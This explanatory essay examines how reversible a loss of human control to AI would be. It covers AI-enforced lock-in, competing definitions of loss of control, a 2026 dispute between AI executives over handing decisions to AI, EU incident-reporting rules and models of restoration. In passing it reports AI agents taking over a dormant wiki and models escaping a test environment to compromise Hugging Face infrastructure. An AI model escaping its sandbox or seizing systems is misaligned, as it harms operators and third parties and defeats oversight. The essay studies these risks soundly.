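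In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, would remove several causes of political change: dictators die, their successors quarrel or want different things, and officials stop believing in the cause. Past experience suggests that, if people lost control, these causes would otherwise keep the new order from lasting for ever.

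They first claim that people could preserve a set of goals almost perfectly. The meaning of a constitution changes as new judges interpret it, but an AI system that understands its founders' intentions can be stored as data and consulted in any later century. Keeping several copies protects the data from decay. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority among three copies is wrong about 3 times in a million, and the majority among five about once in 100 million. Machines can compare the copies and repair errors before they accumulate.

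Second, they claim that AI systems could run an institution that pursues those goals. Such systems need not age, and the institution could check each new one against the stored original before giving it any power. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They argue only that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it.

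In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compared present-day society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may soon set. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) answers the common objection that the effects of anything people do now will fade over time. It describes several coming developments that could make effects last, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and beings that do not die of old age. Which arrangement becomes permanent would depend on what people did beforehand.

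These claims hold only if a regime is extraordinarily reliable. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year has even odds of surviving for about 34 years. For even odds of surviving a million years, the annual chance of ending would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. Nobody has built an institution or machine with a record close to that, or could test one in advance.

Errors and competition are both reasons to doubt that such a regime would last. Comparing copies corrects random faults, but not mistakes that all the copies share. If the founders described their goals badly, the system would preserve the bad description and might eventually fail because of it. A rigid institution also risks losing to others that adapt, as long as it has serious rivals.

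The fall of an AI-run regime does not by itself put people back in charge. Two AI-run states could compete for centuries, each overtaking the other, without any human having influence over either. An error could also destroy one AI-run government and leave another to replace it. Competition and errors make change more likely, but people will regain control only if someone is also willing and able to give it back to them.

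AI-driven growth would do little to pay for fully restoring human control, because the extra income comes from the system people would be giving up. It would help more with a partial restoration, such as paying for well-staffed human courts while AI continued to run the factories.

If an arrangement resists change for even fifty years, the loss of control is practically irreversible over any period a government is likely to choose. A forecaster therefore does not have to settle what could last for a million years.

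### Two ways to define loss of control

Researchers use "loss of control" for very different events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Two later papers differ on what people lose and how to measure it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted a definition that officials could use to prepare for emergencies. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees of severity. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as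 with human extinction. The threshold between the first two is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from an American assessment of national risks.

They rate each scenario on two scales, severity and persistence. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is happening. They compare interrupting it to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again. A loss could therefore score low on persistence because people stopped it quickly, even if they never repaired the damage.

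Stix and colleagues also use the same estimate of economic damage for both scales, because the scenarios give too little detail about persistence to measure it separately. The chart therefore cannot show a permanent loss that does little economic damage, or a brief one that does a lot. Relative disempowerment might be the first kind, since the economy could be growing throughout, but they exclude disempowerment from their study because it is so uncertain.

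*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people must be able to choose and change their goals, to observe, decide and act in a continuing loop, and to muster enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of their organisation must also work towards compatible ends.

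On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if a faulty system disrupts the food supply. An AI can cause such a loss even if it is far less capable than people. Loss of control can also be partial, affecting only small matters or only some groups.

Suppose a town lets an AI system allocate its public housing. The system follows the priorities the council set ten years ago, and most tenants are satisfied. The council now wants to give families with young children higher priority, but nobody on its staff can change the system, and the supplier refuses to.

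| | Stix and colleagues | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | The ability to contain an AI system that is doing harm | The ability to set goals and achieve them |
| How they treat degree | Three categories, based on economic damage | A matter of who has control, and at what level |
| How they treat duration | How hard it is to interrupt the harm | No minimum duration in the definition |
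| The town's housing | At most a deviation, since the damage is small | The council has lost control of housing priorities |

The first definition is more useful to an emergency planner deciding which incidents need a national response. The second is better for judging whether people still direct their institutions, because it counts the council's loss even though the tenants are content. It also includes the ability to change goals, which people would lose in the lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe. But it does not cover whether a loss will last, so an assessor has to add a period and identify who could restore control. In the town's case, that might be a court that could order the supplier to cooperate.

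### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly debated whether people should hand decisions to AI more capable than themselves. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe people will give authority to such systems and in many cases should. According to Mills, they reason that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical.

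The article also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he had said that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

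Two rival executives took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify people giving up the right to govern themselves. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills explains that Amodei opposed AI governing society but thought it often desirable for AI to complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. Amodei also said it might make sense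 to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI on its own.

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its original article.

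On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The effect of such limits would depend on what they were and whether other companies accepted them.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have endorsed the idea more openly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but objects that the companies reject a handover while having no workable plan for staying in control of superintelligent AI, short of not building it.

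Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should remain in charge, so their stated positions are closer than their argument suggests. Amodei distinguishes between handing tasks to AI and handing it government, but the two may not be separable. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens have influence over governments partly because they do so many of society's tasks. If that is right, an executive at any company in the dispute could sincerely oppose handing government to AI while selling the products that bring it about.

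Belief that a handover to AI is inevitable could also help cause it, much as Hiroshima's traders might have abandoned the city centre if they had expected others to stay away. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball argues against this fatalism and for people keeping control of their institutions. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want people to lose power permanently but saw no other possible outcome once superintelligence exists. One anonymous remark cannot show how common this view is, but developers who hold it are unlikely to include ways for people to take decisions back from AI.

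### A profile of the loss

The table separates what people had observed by December 2026 from what they forecast.

| Criterion | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reversal | Some companies rely heavily on AI. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September 2026 | Whole economies and armies could not take decisions back from AI without losing much of their income or strength |
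| Restoration time | No developer has managed to recall widely copied weights. No country has lost control to AI, so nobody has measured a recovery | Decades if those who benefit resist, and possibly millions of years under an AI-run institution that can defend itself |
| Knowledge | Most public bodies still employ people who made decisions before AI. Studies of lost skill cover only a few tasks | People stop training for roles they expect AI to fill, and laws become too complex for them to follow without it |
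| People motivated to restore | Leading executives and politicians say people must stay in control, but some developers see its loss as unavoidable | Those who want control back no longer have labour or taxes to withhold |

The figure for Anthropic's code, from The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), measures dependence. It does not show that the company's staff have lost control, since they may still choose what to build and review the result. An AI developer is also likely to use AI much more than a typical company or ministry.

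Nearly everything in the right-hand column rests on reasoning and analogy. The forecasts of high cost and lost leverage are better supported because rentier states and businesses that depend on one supplier offer partial precedents. The forecast of a regime lasting millions of years has no precedent.

People may lose their leverage over government before the other conditions for recovery disappear. A government could stop needing most people's work while the country still has elections, trained officials and a public that wants to decide for itself. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could also track the share of their revenue that comes from taxing people's work. Most already publish the figures needed to estimate it, and a steady fall would give some warning while people could still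 influence the government through strikes and votes.

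## How AI law defines irreversible damage

The law on AI deals mostly with faster damage than a gradual loss of influence over government, and part of it already depends on whether the damage is reversible. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or power supply, to report serious incidents to national authorities. As the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* sets out, an incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

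- death or serious harm to health
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

A supplier has two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report most other harms.

Disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious to require a report on its own. On 28 April 2025 a blackout hit nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and engineers had restored power almost everywhere by the next morning. If an AI system had caused it, the disruption would have been serious but not irreversible, and the supplier would have had to report it only because of other effects, such as deaths.

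### Five signs of an irreversible disruption

The Act does not define "irreversible". The Commission's draft guidance lists five factors, starting with whether people must rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available. Both involve repairing the damage. For example, manufacturers usually build large power transformers to order and may take more than two years to deliver one, but the owner eventually gets a working transformer.

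Contamination of water, soil or air also counts, with no minimum extent or duration. The definition could therefore cover both a chlorine leak that disperses within hours and radioactive caesium, half of which remains after thirty years.

The draft also treats the loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, as irreversible if nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them. This depends largely on whether copies exist. On 26 September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed about 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files, which had no outside backup. The fire also shut down hundreds of other government systems, but officials restored most of them within about two months.

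Another sign is the permanent disablement of a "critical node", such as a rail junction, a power substation or the station where an undersea cable comes ashore. The draft counts a node as permanently disabled if replacing it would take years, so the damage can count as "permanent" even if the node can eventually be replaced.

The last sign is the destruction of a satellite that leaves its orbital slot or radio frequency vacant, if replacing the satellite would require a procedure that typically lasts years. Replacement is difficult partly because an operator that stops using a registered frequency for too long can lose its legal right to it.

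Most of this damage can be repaired. Lost records cannot be recovered if no copy survives, and some contamination may be permanent, but people can replace equipment, substations and satellites. The Commission is therefore using a practical test of how difficult and slow repair would be. It does not specify how many of the five signs must be present or how many years of repair would be too long. The FAO's seabed guidelines do give a range of years.

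The test does not depend on whether anyone will make the repair. An electricity company that loses a substation will almost certainly replace it, so over ten years the loss is costly but recoverable. The loss could still count as irreversible under the draft if the new equipment took three years to arrive. That makes sense for an emergency report, because the region may need help during those three years.

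### Reporting before anyone is sure

Two days may be too short to find out whether engineers can repair a damaged turbine or whether a backup works. If the supplier still doesn't know whether the damage is irreversible, the Commission wants it to send an initial report anyway, and the Act allows that report to be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, so it may have to act within nine days of the supplier learning about the incident.

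This rule reasonably favours false alarms over missed ones, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time, while a missing one could leave a region without help. But it works only if suppliers recognise their uncertainty. A supplier that wrongly believes it can fix the damage quickly has no reason to report early. Canada's government was similarly optimistic when it closed the cod fishery for two years.

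### A duty with little to apply to

The European Commission took comments on the draft guidance until 7 November 2025, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026. Several of the draft's lists of examples are incomplete, and one sentence stops before giving its conditions.

The reporting duty took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in the European Union's *Article 73*. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by their use, such as hiring or lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The regulation did not postpone Article 73, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it probably applies to almost nothing before those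 dates. Even then, the Act will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Suppliers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

The test for infrastructure will also be narrow if the final guidance follows the draft. Other EU laws already require operators of power, water and gas networks to report incidents, so the Commission concludes that the Act requires suppliers of AI for those networks to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The supplier of an AI system that rations electricity would have to report that the system had systematically cut off poor districts, but not that it had wrecked a substation.

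The network operator would have to report the wrecked substation under the other laws, usually with a first warning within 24 hours. But reporting under those laws depends on how severe the disruption is, not on whether it is reversible. Another passage of the draft treats irreversible disruptions reported under one of these laws as serious incidents under the AI Act too, so the Commission still has to settle which rule prevails.

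### The most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025.

According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Some harms that are harder to reverse therefore have longer deadlines. Death is strictly irreversible, and nobody can reliably recall stolen weights, yet developers have longer to report either than to report the loss of a substation that engineers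 can replace. The more likely reason for the two-day deadline is that people without power or water continue to suffer until someone helps them.

Developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It is unclear when the final report would be due if the damage is never repaired.

Under the Code, developers should also assess risks before harm occurs, and for this the Code uses a broader idea of reversibility. An appendix to its Safety and Security chapter lists features that help make a risk "systemic", which roughly means that it could cause large-scale harm across society. One is that the harm would be "difficult or impossible to reverse". This covers both permanent changes and lasting ones that would take extraordinary effort or resources to remedy, so the Code treats strict and practical irreversibility alike. Ordinary expense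 is not enough to meet this test, just as a state is excused from repairing its wrongs only if the burden is out of all proportion.

The appendix also lists loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as a risk that developers must assess. This definition does not cover a town council that could shut down its housing system but no longer has anyone who could do the system's work.

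In practice, a developer may report harm that is far from irreversible. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported its AI agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the takeover does not obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. Hennis thinks such reports are easier to make because, under the Code, they are not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code also calls for developers to take account of near misses, which the Act does not mention.

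In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, but companies' goodwill may not last. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

### Size instead of reversibility in American states

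California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has no test of reversibility. It defines a catastrophic risk mainly by size, as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses deaths, injuries and $1 billion in damage as criteria.

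The size of a loss is easier to establish than its irreversibility, but a law that measures only size can cover repairable damage and miss permanent losses. Suppose a cyberattack by an AI system does $2 billion of damage to factories, and their owners repair it within three years. That damage would exceed California's billion-dollar threshold. If the attack instead destroyed the only copy of a small region's land registry, the loss might never reach the threshold, even though families could no longer prove what they owned.

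### Cost and time, but not skill or motivation

The table compares these tests with the four criteria. The entries for property and the environment come from the Commission's factors for judging whether such harm is serious.

| Legal test | Reversal cost | Restoration time | Knowledge | People motivated to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, EU draft | Rebuilding, scarce equipment | Replacement taking years | Essential records | – |
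| Property, EU draft | Cost of repair or replacement | Permanence of the damage | – | – |
| Environment, EU draft | – | Short, medium or long-lasting damage | – | – |
| Systemic risk, Code of Practice | Extraordinary effort or resources | Persistent changes | – | – |
| Catastrophic risk, California | – | – | – | – |

California's row is empty because the size of a loss does not show how hard it would be to reverse. The two EU tests for property and the environment treat reversibility as one factor among several, so reversible damage can still be serious. They also come closest to stating a baseline. Authorities must consider the environment's condition before the damage and whether a property's owner can restore it to its former state. Warsaw's rebuilt Old Town would fail the property test if "former state" meant the town as it stood in 1939.

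The draft includes knowledge only in the form of records, so losing a hospital's patient files could count as irreversible damage, but losing the staff's ability to read the scans in those files would not.

The Act does require organisations using high-risk AI to put competent, trained people with the necessary authority in charge of overseeing it, but the European Union has postponed that rule along with the others. It has also weakened a general duty on "AI literacy". Organisations once had to ensure that their staff had enough of it, but now need only take measures to support it. AI literacy means knowing enough about AI to make informed decisions about using it, so it would not replace the lost ability to do the job without AI.

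These gaps probably exist because regulators need facts that someone can check within days. An engineer can inspect a substation and ask a manufacturer how long a new transformer would take, but nobody can establish in two days whether a profession will still want its old skills back in fifteen years, or whether a future parliament will pay to restore them. A test that depended on motivation would also let an operator make damage count as irreversible by refusing to repair it.

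However, a test that leaves out motivation and considers only the difficulty of repair would have classed much of the lasting damage to East Germany's city centres as reversible.

### Losses without an incident

Slow losses are harder to fit into the law because they may involve no incident. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification, a drop in accuracy or temporary downtime. Radiologists can lose their skills while the AI works as its supplier promised. The first reportable event might be an outage that harms patients, years after the hospital lost the ability to cope without the AI.

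The Act's category of "widespread infringement" looks more promising because it concerns harm to collective interests, and the Commission's examples include the functioning of democratic institutions. But it covers only acts or omissions that break EU law, and the draft excludes any infringement that is not also a serious incident. If a thousand councils each lawfully bought an AI system and let their experienced officials go, they would have nothing to report. California's law would exclude this case too, because it requires a single incident.

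Lawmakers could make a slow loss reportable by requiring yearly tests of unaided skill and setting a threshold for reporting. Suppose a hospital's radiologists can find 80 of every 100 tumours without AI, and that number falls by two each year. If the hospital had to report a fall of ten from the first recorded score, it would report in the fifth year. If the fall were instead measured from the previous year's score, the hospital would never have to report, even after the score reached zero, because the baseline would drop each year too.

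The Code provides a limited basis for looking ahead. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers agree to consider current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. They also accept that they need to start keeping track before they learn of an incident, because information about it may be lost or scattered by then. Both points apply to lost skills, but hospitals and public bodies, which the Code does not bind, hold most of the relevant information.

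## Combining the criteria and deciding under uncertainty

The European Commission's draft lists five signs of an irreversible disruption but does not specify how many must be present. An assessor who judges a loss by its reversal cost, its restoration time, the surviving knowledge and the people motivated to restore it must also decide how many of these criteria have to count against recovery. The assessor could call a loss practically irreversible only when all four do, or when any one does. Alternatively, the assessor could use all four to estimate the probability that somebody restores what was lost within the stated period.

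### All four, any one, or a probability

Requiring all four criteria would miss many lasting losses. East Germany had people who knew how to rebuild its bombed city centres, but the centres decayed for decades because the government did not want to restore them. A loss can also last when people want to reverse it. Kisarawe's villagers want their water back but cannot pay for it.

No single criterion is enough to show that a loss is irreversible, because people have repaired, or are still repairing, losses that met one of them. For more than a century, Poles lacked the power to restore their state. The ozone layer over Antarctica needs about 79 years to recover, which is longer than a political career. Almost all the experts on Fogbank had gone by the time the United States needed it again.

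A single criterion is enough to judge a loss irreversible only in extreme cases. If nobody will ever want the thing back, or nobody could rediscover how to make it, having the money and time to restore it makes no difference. In less extreme cases, an obstacle only lowers the chance of recovery, and several moderate obstacles can lower it more than one serious one. The table shows the chance that each condition for recovery holds for two hypothetical losses.

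| | Affordable | Quick enough | Knowledge survives | Someone tries | All four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 24% |
| Loss B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 40% | 34% |

A rule that classified any loss with a figure below 50 per cent as practically irreversible would include B but not A, although A is less likely to recover.

The last column multiplies the four figures, which is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they rarely are. If one thing, such as national prosperity, supplied the money, the experts and the campaigners, the conditions would tend to hold or fail together, and Loss A's chance could be as high as 70 per cent. If each condition tended to fail when the others held, the chance could be close to zero. For the same reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* warns against multiplying separate estimates of the chances that humanity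 avoids extinction, collapse and disempowerment.

The high cost of restoring something can also remove the motivation to try. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for lost human expertise. Beyond it, rebuilding the expertise would mean competing with AI systems that already do the work, and would take so much investment that institutions would have no rational reason to try. The threshold would depend on how fast AI improves, how much people have delegated to it and which institutions have lost capacity. The paper leaves where the threshold lies as a research question, so nobody can use it as a test yet. But the link between cost and motivation is a good reason to estimate the overall chance of restoration instead of scoring the two separately.

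### Warnings and write-offs

Conservation biologists have been combining criteria under uncertainty for more than thirty years. By 2025 they had assessed 172,620 species for the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), according to *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026). A species counts as threatened if it meets any one of five criteria, such as a steep fall in numbers or a small and shrinking range. Assessors can therefore classify a species even when they lack data for some criteria. If they know too little to judge, they call it "Data Deficient". When the figures are uncertain, they report every category that fits and choose one according to how much risk they are willing to accept.

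Declaring a species extinct is much harder. Biologists must search all its known or likely habitat, at the right times of day and year, until no reasonable doubt remains that the last individual has died. The Red List uses a lenient rule for raising the alarm and a strict one for declaring extinction because a false alarm wastes some conservation money, while ending protection too soon may let a surviving species die out.

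The same division would work for societal losses. One bad sign, such as a training course with no new students, is enough reason to investigate, but calling the loss practically irreversible should require an estimate of the overall chance of restoration.

Red List assessors also measure declines over several generations of the species, because slow-breeding animals can die out as fast as others but recover more slowly. An assessor of a lost craft or profession could similarly base the period on how long its training takes.

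### Two proposals for AI

Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, proposes a Systemic Irreversibility Baseline, a threshold at which regulators should add precautions in advance to their usual reliance on repair. A harm crosses it by meeting three conditions together:

- Nobody can return the affected system to a state that works as well as before.
- The harm changes whom people trust, or the standing of institutions, across many decisions.
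- It spreads through networks faster than a central authority can correct it.

Regulators would then require safeguards such as traceable human oversight and records of where online content came from. For an irreversible harm that stays local, the supplier would be liable without anyone having to prove fault. Job losses caused by AI that works as intended would be a matter for economic policy.

Only the first of the three conditions concerns irreversibility. The other two describe how widely and quickly a harm spreads, which helps in deciding who should respond. Together, the conditions suit synthetic misinformation, one of Duseja's main examples, but they would miss a profession that loses its skill over twenty years, because a central authority has time to react to that, even if it never does. Duseja also defines a harm as effectively irreversible when repairing it is not feasible within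 the period that matters to governments. That definition may leave out the loss of East Germany's old centres, which nobody rebuilt even though doing so was arguably feasible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* instead measures irreversibility as a probability, I = 1 − Q. Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, given that AI has already contributed to a civilisation-wide catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and I is 20 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe with a permanent outcome is 2 per cent.

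The paper treats I as a forecast made before the outcome is known, not as a physical property of the damage. Failure to recover by some date does not prove that a loss is permanent, so an assessor who has measured "not restored by 2050" should report only that.

The value of I can also rise while the world becomes safer. If recoverable catastrophes have an 8 per cent chance and permanent ones 2 per cent, I is 20 per cent. If a new safeguard cuts these chances to 2 and 1 per cent, the chance of a permanent catastrophe halves, but I rises to 33 per cent because the safeguard mostly prevents recoverable catastrophes.

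The main drawback of I for gradual losses is that it applies only after a catastrophe. The paper puts disempowerment without a catastrophe in a separate term.

An assessor can adapt the idea by letting Q be the chance that someone will reverse a particular loss within the stated period. The IPCC calls an outcome "very unlikely" if its chance is at most 10 per cent and "likely" if its chance is at least 66 per cent. By those thresholds, a loss is practically irreversible if Q is 10 per cent or less, and costly but recoverable if Q is 66 per cent or more. Assessors should report losses in between as undecided, as biologists do when they list a species as "Possibly Extinct".

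### How often people try

One way to estimate Q is to ask how often people make a serious attempt at restoration and how often an attempt works. If attempts arise at an average rate of λ a year and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in T years is

1 − e^(−λpT)

If people attempt restoration once every twenty years on average (λ = 0.05) and each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of restoration is about 36 per cent within 30 years and 78 per cent within a century, and it approaches certainty after that. The loss is slow to repair, but someone will probably succeed as long as people keep trying.

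The result is very different if attempts become rarer, for instance because supporters die and are not replaced. If the rate of attempts falls by a fraction d each year, the total expected number of future successes is only λp/d, so the chance that anyone ever succeeds is 1 − e^(−λp/d).

| Yearly fall in attempts | Restored within 30 years | Ever restored | Ever restored, if nothing has worked after 30 years |
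|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| 1% | 32% | 78% | 67% |
| 5% | 21% | 26% | 6% |
| 10% | 13% | 14% | under 1% |

If attempts fall by 5 per cent a year, the chance that the loss is ever restored is about 26 per cent, and most of that chance lies in the first few decades. After about 21 years without success, the chance that anyone will ever succeed drops below 10 per cent. The loss is then practically irreversible over any period, even though the damage itself has not changed. The difference between steady and falling attempts is modest at 30 years but much larger afterwards, so a forecaster who looked only at the 30-year column would miss most of it.

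All four criteria affect these numbers. Motivation and money determine how often people try, while knowledge and money affect whether they succeed. Restoration time limits which attempts finish before the deadline. If a successful attempt takes 20 years, only those begun in the first ten years can finish within a 30-year period, and the chance of restoration with steady attempts falls from 36 to 14 per cent.

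The model's weakest assumption is that each attempt's chance of success is independent of the others. The Polish risings of 1830 and 1863 failed against the same empire, so their outcomes were hardly independent. A success rate of 30 per cent might mean a 70 per cent chance that an obstacle defeats every attempt and a 30 per cent chance that there is no obstacle. In that case, people who kept trying would still have only a 30 per cent chance of ever succeeding, unless something removed the obstacle.

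An assessor also has to work out whether attempts really are becoming rarer. Biologists face a similar problem when nobody has seen a species for years. Alroy (2014), in *A simple Bayesian method of inferring extinction*, points out that most methods calculate the chance of no sightings if the species is alive, whereas people want to know the chance that it is extinct given the lack of sightings.

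An assessor considering a lost institution might begin by thinking it equally likely that the number of attempts to restore it each year is steady or falling by 5 per cent a year. Thirty years without a restoration would raise the probability that attempts are falling only from 50 to 55 per cent, because a long wait is common in both cases. Thirty years without any serious attempt would raise it to 67 per cent. Counting attempts, including failed ones, is therefore more informative than waiting for a success.

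### Giving up too early and too late

The Cebu flowerpecker, a small bird from the Philippine island of Cebu, was rediscovered in 1992 after 86 years without a record. Biologists had assumed it was extinct at least forty years earlier because they presumed the island had no forest left (Butchart, Stattersfield and Brooks, 2006, *Going or gone*). Conservationists call this mistake the "Romeo error", after Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Stuart Butchart later told Audubon that Cebu would have much more forest today if nobody had made that assumption in the 1950s.

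Judging a societal loss irreversible can likewise make it irreversible. In the model with steady attempts, an official verdict that discouraged half of the attempts would cut the chance of restoration within 30 years from 36 to 20 per cent. A verdict that ended all of them would cut the chance to zero, and the forecast would then look correct even though it had been wrong.

The opposite mistake is to expect a recovery that never comes. In *Inferring extinctions III*, Akçakaya, Keith and colleagues (2017) list two consequences for biologists, wasted conservation money and an underestimate of how many species are disappearing. Butchart and colleagues, for example, counted nine bird extinctions in the last quarter of the twentieth century, but 17 once they included species that had very probably died out. In a society, the mistake can also weaken prevention, since people take less care of something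 they expect to get back. Canada's promise that cod fishing would resume in two years gave fishing families a reason to wait for jobs that did not return.

Akçakaya and colleagues propose setting the threshold for declaring a species extinct according to how much harm would come from declaring it wrongly or from failing to declare it. For example, a health ministry could keep a small team of radiologists who still read scans unaided for $3 million over ten years. If regaining the skill nationally would be worth $50 million, the team is worth funding as long as it raises the chance of recovery by more than 6 percentage points. If the chance of recovery were 8 per cent with the team and zero without it, the loss would be practically irreversible on the IPCC's scale, but the ministry should still fund the team. The forecast of recovery and the decision to give up should therefore be in separate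 documents, or at least separate paragraphs.

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the chance of recovery depends on whether the loss has already happened. Before a loss, too much pessimism about recovery usually just delays a benefit. Afterwards, it can prevent recovery. Decision-makers should therefore be slow to rely on recovery when considering whether to risk a loss, but they should not rule it out quickly once the loss has happened.

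### The value of waiting

As with the redwood forest, it can be better to delay an irreversible step until more is known. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that this holds even for someone who does not mind risk. Environmental economists call the gain from waiting quasi-option value, to distinguish it from the older concept of option value.

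As an example, a public agency could let an AI system decide benefit claims. In the first five years, the system would save $10 million. In the next five, it is equally likely to save another $10 million or to cause $30 million of damage. The agency will know which by the start of that second period, whether or not it has adopted the system. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, where k is the cost of undoing the adoption.

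| Choice | First five years | Next five, if good | Next five, if bad | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt for good | 10 | 10 | −30 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Adopt, and undo if bad | 10 | 10 | −k | 15 − k/2 |

The options in the first two rows are worth the same. Waiting is worth 5 more than either, because the agency can adopt the system if the news is good and avoid it if the news is bad.

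If the agency can undo the adoption, adopting now is better than waiting only when k is below 20. But once it has adopted the system and the news is bad, undoing the adoption is worthwhile until k reaches 30, because keeping the system would cost 30. So when k is between 20 and 30, the agency should not adopt the system now, and its willingness to remove it later does not show that adopting is a sensible gamble.

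The last row assumes that the agency will actually undo the adoption, which fails when a loss is practically irreversible. At a cost of 10, removal looks easily cheap enough to justify adopting now. But if the probability that anyone will carry it out is only r, the expected total is 10r, and adopting beats waiting only if r is above one half. A vendor's assurance that a customer can leave at any time concerns k. The agency also needs to estimate r, which depends on whether it will still have trained officials and someone who wants them to take over.

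OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, stresses that waiting has value only if it brings information. In its example, an agency that learned nothing by waiting would still expect a loss of 10 from adopting in the second period, so it would never adopt, and waiting would be worth 0.

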